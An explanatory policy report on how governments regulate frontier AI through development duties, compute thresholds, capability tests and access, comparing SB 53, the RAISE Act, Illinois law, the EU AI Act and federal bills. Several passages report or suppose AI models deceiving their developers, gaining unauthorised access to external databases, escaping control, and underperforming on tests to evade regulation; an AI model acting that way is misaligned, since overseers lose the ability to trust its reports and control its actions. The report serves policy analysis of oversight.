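# Four ways governments can regulate frontier AI (development, compute, capability and access) and how long each stays effective

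## Where governments can act on frontier AI, and what makes a lever durable

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as filtering spam. Building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and only five to ten firms in the United States do it, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

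Governments want influence over these models largely because the same skill can be used to help or to harm. A model that can find a flaw in a program for the program's owner can also find it for an intruder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

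A lever is a point at which a government can act on frontier AI. An opinion piece in UN Today names four: development (how a company builds a model), compute (the supply of the specialised chips it needs), capability (what the model can do) and access (who may use it). A lever's durability is how long it keeps its intended effect without a redesign. For example, a telephone safety rule that applied only to corded phones would have become less effective as people switched to cordless and mobile phones.

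### From the chip factory to the user

A company needs chips to build a new AI model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories rely in turn on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. The compute lever acts on this supply chain. One tool is the export control, a rule requiring a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. For example, a chip company in California might need a licence before shipping processors to a customer abroad.

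Most of this computing power ends up in large data centres, where governments can still regulate it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists a global registry, identity checks on buyers and limits built into the hardware that would block an unauthorised training run.

The company pre-trains the model in the data centre, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When it makes mistakes, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

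Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step such as multiplying two numbers. A training run on 50,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second for 60 days, would use slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. This run would slightly exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 53 (2025), California's law on frontier models.

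The development lever also applies at this stage. A law can require the company to write a safety plan before the run starts, or to guard the weights against theft. The strongest form of the lever delays the model itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level.

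Pre-training yields a raw model. In post-training, the company trains it further on chosen examples, such as radiology scans, or by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Post-training has usually taken less compute than pre-training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from extra compute at the time of use. Training methods also improve each year, reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability, which is called algorithmic progress. At a threefold gain a year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, a model that took nine weeks to train would take one week on the same machines two years later.

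The company, and sometimes a government institute, then tests whether the model can, for example, break into a computer network or talk a beginner through growing a virus. The capability lever depends on results like these. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as in hacking or biology, above which a duty or restriction applies. A model that breaks into the test network might have to stay under tighter security than one that fails.

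Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it, for instance to write code for the next model. It can begin long before customers see the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal systems with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions, including permission to launch training runs. Whether a law covers internal deployment depends on its wording. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the European Union's AI Act, Kwon and Casper point to provisions on systems "put into service" for a company's "own use", which suggest that the Act applies. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

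The company may release the model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on computers it controls while customers send requests over the internet. Running the trained model to produce each reply is called inference, as distinct from training. The provider can check who its customers are, keep logs and cut people off. A government can use the access lever through the provider, by deciding who may be a customer or when the service may open. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline acted at this stage. Companies also restrict access without being told to. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, by its own account its most capable model at the time, from the public and gave it to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions, according to UN Today.

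A company may also release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Universities can then study it on their own machines, but criminal gangs can also strip out its safeguards. Nobody can recall the model after its release, so a government that wants to limit who has it must act beforehand.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. A government that wanted to control use as tightly as training would therefore have to monitor far more machines.

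### Trigger and obligation

Every legal rule along this path has a trigger, which determines whom it covers, and an obligation, which is what they must do. SB 53's trigger is training compute, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

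A rule's trigger and its obligation can become outdated at different times. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a case in which the trigger became outdated first. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models mainly on the basis of their training compute and required their developers to submit safety plans. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. The bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, although a safety plan would have made as much sense for it as for many larger models.

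An obligation can also become outdated even when its trigger still covers the right company. Kwon and Casper observe that many duties assume separate product launches, with an assessment at each, while staff may retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously. When they do, the assessment on file no longer describes the system in use.

The choice of trigger limits which obligations can work, because some triggers can't be measured until late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) distinguishes triggers based on the developer (such as its head count), the cost of building the model, the model's measured abilities, and its impact (such as the number of users). A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test the model only once it exists and count users only after release. By then it is too late to require care with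 the training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's annual spending on AI research or compute, since they expect the companies at the frontier to change more slowly than their models. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a hugely influential model, and a size test would also cover large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. This objection applies more strongly to head count than to AI spending, though a company that made a cheap enough breakthrough could also stay below a spending threshold.

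Few laws use only one lever. SB 53 uses compute to decide whom it covers, places duties on development, and requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight, so that control over compute helps enforce rules on development. There are other ways to group these tools. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, starts with the actors and maps the levers available to each. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how British governments long used a simpler division, leaving existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and not regulating its development.

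### How a lever weakens

A lever can weaken because its measure no longer tracks the risk, because the thing it controls has spread beyond the government's reach, or because it has lost its legal authority or political support.

A regulatory measure becomes a less accurate guide to a model's capability when some of it comes from sources the rule does not count. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from advances in the underlying model. Developers and users get these gains by giving a model more computing time per question, connecting it to software tools, or supplying restricted data. One technique that uses more computing time per question brought Qwen3-4B, a small model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini without changing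 its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, a US executive order no longer in force and Britain's voluntary code, and found that all three use training compute and none mentions inference. Goemans and colleagues expect rules on models to remain important but want other kinds of rules alongside them.

Chips, weights and capabilities can all spread beyond a government's control. Regulators can lose track of chips through smuggling or through lawful sales to many small buyers. Barnett worries that even if most computing power stays in large, visible data centres, the remainder could be enough for one big hidden training run. Weights spread more easily, since copying a file costs almost nothing and ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines. Capabilities can spread without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student"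 model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a cheap way to pass on advanced capabilities, including those of closed models. A Hoover Institution paper concludes that no jurisdiction can limit on its own what capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public and the compute is for sale. Barnett's account of the chip supply chain casts doubt on the point about compute, at least while a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips.

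Governments can lose regulatory authority even when the technology hasn't changed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report their largest training runs. That requirement ended when the next administration rescinded the order. Political support can also decline gradually. Barnett expects restraint to become harder to pursue as the economy and the military come to depend on AI, and as AI companies gain money and influence to lobby with.

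Some of this damage is easier to repair than the rest. A legislature can pass a lapsed law again. Barnett rates company influence as reversible, the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse.

### What to ask of any lever

What does the lever act on? A crate of chips, a file of weights and a test score are very different things to police.

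Legal power alone may not be enough to make a lever work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, to carry out mandatory tests before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would hold only when the agency had the staff and tools to keep pace with new models.

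What erodes it: better methods, wider supply, a change of government?

A lever's durability also depends on how quickly it loses its effect compared with the time a government needs to notice and respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions still fit frontier AI. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

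## Development: legal duties and limits on building a model

Governments regulate development by setting duties that a company must meet while building a model. The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan, and the heaviest would limit how fast a company's models may improve. The laws now in force are closer to the lightest. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Congress has passed no equivalent, although its members have drafted several.

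### Publishing a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's written procedure for finding and reducing the worst risks from its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. All three state laws centre on "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

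The company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and which precautions they require. The state receives the published framework, with trade secrets blacked out, and a transparency report on each new model. Under the Illinois law, the company must review its framework every year, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore lower its own standards without breaking the law.

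A company breaks the law if it ignores its framework or misleads the public about following it, and the attorney general can then sue. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment signed in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also gave the state's financial regulator broad authority to write and enforce rules under the Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

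The EU's fines are much larger. Its AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Most of them qualify by exceeding a compute threshold, and the European Commission can designate others case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. Providers must test these models (including by attacking them as an adversary would), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

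Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework much like the American ones, but they must also give it to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each model. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

The figures for the three states in this table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

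| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
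| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Not required by the Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus in these laws on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. People disagree about whether that is enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues that governments should begin by requiring transparency because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to set the rules that protect public safety and called for the government to write binding standards. A framework that the company writes can keep up with new methods without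 new legislation, but the company also decides how strict it is.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports are meant to alert the government when something has gone wrong, whereas a framework describes what a company plans to do. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline in all three states is 24 hours.

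Under the Illinois law and SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report a theft if the thieves had not yet used the weights. Signatories to the EU's code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights.

Under California's SB 53, a model that deceives its developer can count as an incident even when nobody is hurt, provided the deception takes place outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This provision matters because of the events of 2026, when models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's (2026) guide to carrying out SB 53. If a model broke into another company's systems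 and caused $10 million in damage, the developer might have to report it only if the model had also deceived its overseers. Ziosi lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the problems California still has to fix.

These laws protect whistleblowers partly because a state can't penalise a developer for failing to report an incident if the state never hears about it. In Illinois, a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It may not retaliate against covered employees who go to the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on training data and notices something alarming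 may fall outside it.

### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to require someone outside the company to check its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this goes significantly beyond the California and New York laws. From 1 January 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, although the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes away.

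The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The law defines the job as an audit of compliance, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass while one that sometimes falls short of an ambitious framework could fail.

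It's also unclear who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for accountants, that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

Six companies have promised to hire external auditors a year before Illinois requires it. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines were added in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable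 for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary and carry no penalties. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still have met its own deadline. The accord may still help Illinois, because auditors who start in 2027 will have some experience by the time the state's law requires them.

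### Notice of training and licences to train

A notice requirement gives a government warning that a company is about to build something new, which frameworks and audits don't. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the Act's compute threshold. Companies plan their largest training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. A provider that fails to notify risks the same fines as for other breaches. The United States had a similar reporting duty under President Biden's 2023 executive order until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

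From 1 January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers matters such as the company's identity, offices, ownership and contacts, and includes no information about its next training run. The company renews the statement every year and pays a fee.

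Under a licensing rule, the company would need permission before it started training. It would submit its plans for the run, its security arrangements and its planned tests, and the regulator could refuse permission or attach conditions. Training without a licence would be illegal even if no one was harmed. Neither the EU nor any of the three states has such a rule. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS, but the federal government has since moved away from the idea. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which set up voluntary testing, expressly provides that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

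The case for licensing training is that many of the dangers come before release. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and employees may start using the model the same week. But nobody can test a model before building it, so a regulator would have to judge the application on the planned compute, the company's record and its forecasts of the model's abilities. A licence to train therefore suits conditions on security and staffing better than conditions on what the model can do.

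### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the seven weeks between draft and bill fast for Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

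Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE AI the only bipartisan proposal of the three. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

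Anthropic has written its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October after it leaked. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the original FRONTIER Act. The table compares Anthropic's draft with the three proposals from members of Congress.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What it must satisfy before release | How the government can stop it |
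|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard | The government can block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Federal approval | The government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
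| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | No federal standard, and no power for Commerce to set one | Commerce must persuade a federal court |

The choice of evaluator affects how hard the tests are likely to be. The lawyer Charlie Bullock argues that if evaluators can certify themselves, they will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The original FRONTIER Act dealt with this through standards and licences for evaluators. SAFE AI would avoid this competition by having government staff do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. But the government would need to recruit people whom those companies also want to hire.

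The proposals also differ over who decides whether to block a release. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

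One argument for the court's role is that a government that can block a model on its own authority can also do so for political reasons. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted. But a judge with no prior knowledge of the case may need weeks, and a dangerous model could spread in that time. An emergency order followed by prompt court review would address both concerns better than either text does alone.

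Hashim does say that Anthropic's draft improves on FRONTIER's handling of company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

### Limiting the pace

SAFE AI would go further than the other proposals by letting CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also set bounds on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the first bill to directly tackle the pace of development.

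To limit the growth of capabilities, CAISI would need a test that measures them reliably. Suppose CAISI let a model's score on a set of hacking tasks rise by no more than ten points in six months. A company would find out whether it had complied only after training the model, and it would have a reason to make the model look weaker in tests. A limit on inputs, such as the share of its chips that a company may use for research, is easier to check in advance, but it would become looser over time as better methods let researchers get more from the same chips.

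The bill would impose civil penalties on companies that broke the rules and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months after the president signed the bill. If that happened on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, although a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards.

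California may move sooner. On 7 December 2026 its legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One of the bills, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power a company uses for AI research and development and set a minimum for spending on safety and security. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and the state could impose further speed limits later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but says he would have withheld his support a year earlier because he feared the state would carry out such a bill badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that the risk is worth taking.

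The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the most restrictive of these proposals. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks it as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. A milder limit like SB 27's raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because officials enforcing a cap on research computing have to know how a private company uses its chips.

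### Internal models and automated research

Most of these duties alert a regulator when something visible to outsiders happens, such as a release or an accident, but much of the risk now arises before either. The Illinois law does require large developers to give the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the duty covers "any assessment" that the company makes, so the company largely decides what there is to summarise, and it can also propose a different schedule. The state must restrict the summaries to officials with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. This protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from checking the summaries.

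Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want models independently examined before internal deployment as well as before release. They say companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. SAFE AI would meet this demand by having government evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally. Of all the proposals, this one would show a regulator the most about what is happening inside a company.

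Companies increasingly use their internal models to do AI research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings from its own models. A state that received quarterly summaries would have had only two during those six months, and SAFE AI's 18-month delay is three times as long as that period.

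Automated research is hard to regulate because it may not involve any event that triggers a duty. A developer can use a model to propose experiments, run them and write up the results without putting it on sale, and perhaps without another large training run. This can still shorten the time until the next, more capable model. Ziosi identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may cause very rapid progress, as a new challenge California will need to address.

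The mildest remedy is disclosure. A framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to report how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These reports would be more useful if companies measured AI use the same way, since a regulator can't compare companies that each define "led by AI" differently. SAFE AI would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The effect of this requirement would depend largely on how "meaningful" is defined, since an engineer could approve 500 experiments a day without properly reviewing them.

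### Acting alone

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a voluntary version of the waiting period in SB 27.

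Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because only one company would be delaying part of its work, while its researchers continued smaller experiments and its competitors continued as usual. The delay could still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security.

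A law that bound every American developer would solve only the domestic part of this problem. The foreign part is the basis of the strongest objection to limits on development. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues that no single country can constrain AI development. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need large industrial plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, and argues that AI development leaves them nothing comparable to find. He adds that bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its weights.

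Koonin also doubts that countries would accept restraint. AI brings military as well as economic advantages, so a government that slowed its own companies would fear falling behind. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also offers benefits that doctors, farmers and teachers would not want to give up. He concludes that regulation that slows Western companies more than others is "strategic abdication".

Koonin's conclusion is compatible with most of the duties in force today. He would require frontier companies to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body that could demand fixes, which is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. He warns only that such rules, while creating accountability at home, can't control what other countries build. Incident reports and audits are still useful, since an accident at an American company can harm Americans whatever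 happens elsewhere.

The dispute is over licences and limits on pace, and the answer depends on how long the restraint lasts. If American companies are several months ahead, a pause of a few weeks would use up only part of their lead, but a pause of several years would need other countries to join. Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper that Koonin cites, draws the opposite lesson from the same rivalry and calls for a rapid move to arms control between the United States and China.

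The evidence on public support for limiting AI development is mixed. Koonin wrote in June that public resistance in the United States was directed overwhelmingly at how people use AI, rather than at its development. By December, a poll for the publication Transformer had found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, and legislators had drafted bills to bring one about. But supporting a slowdown is easy before anyone has to give anything up for it, and Koonin predicts that the support would not last once people did.

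His claim about detection is weaker, at least for now. Koonin writes that a 70-billion-parameter model in training on a rented cluster is indistinguishable from a weather forecast. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. With 15 trillion tokens, such a model would need about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the amount that triggers the three state laws. A company could perhaps hide that run, but it would not be building a frontier model. The tens of thousands of chips that a frontier run needs are much harder to hide, and a company that moved abroad would still have to get them from the same few suppliers. Better methods will narrow the gap, however. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, which is the low estimate Barnett cites, a run of the smaller size could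 match today's 10^26 FLOP models in about two and a half years.

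## Training-compute thresholds and how fast they lose their meaning

Most of the legal duties on frontier developers begin at a training-compute threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and Illinois. These thresholds stay the same, while a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, the training compute for the kind of model behind today's chatbots is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

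Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models, only that fraction goes into the formula.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, about 200,000 A100s would need a week to reach Llama's total. Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

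The two methods draw on different records. The developer knows the parameters and tokens, while the company that owns the data centre knows the chips and hours, so a regulator could use one method to check the other.

### What the laws count

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
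| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule | 10^26 | Dropped in 2025 |

In the EU, a model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

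Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that another model writes). SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used, and that developers would have to measure again after every small update. The highest figure they knew of for fine-tuning, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Their second reason is weaker now because developers have since put much more effort into post-training, though nobody outside the companies can say how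 much more. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small fraction of this, so a company could train the model to be much better at hacking and remain far below the limit.

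### The arguments of 2024, and what has happened since

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best measure available for a first filter. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training, and the data centre's owner can confirm it without the developer revealing how the model works. It is also hard to cheat, because cutting training compute while using the same methods would give a company a worse model, whereas the company could deliberately do badly on a test to avoid regulation and lose nothing.

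Training with more compute also costs more money, so a compute threshold keeps small firms out of scope. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, the computing bill is estimated at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

They treat compute as only an indirect measure of danger. More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is looser still. So they want the threshold to determine only which models get a closer look, and tests of those models to determine which precautions each one needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks.

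Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a 2024 essay quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer that draws on the essay, says that cleaner data, better designs and improvements after pre-training can all raise a model's ability without a matching rise in compute, and that risk also depends on how people use the model. Cohere builds models, so it had a commercial interest in the question.

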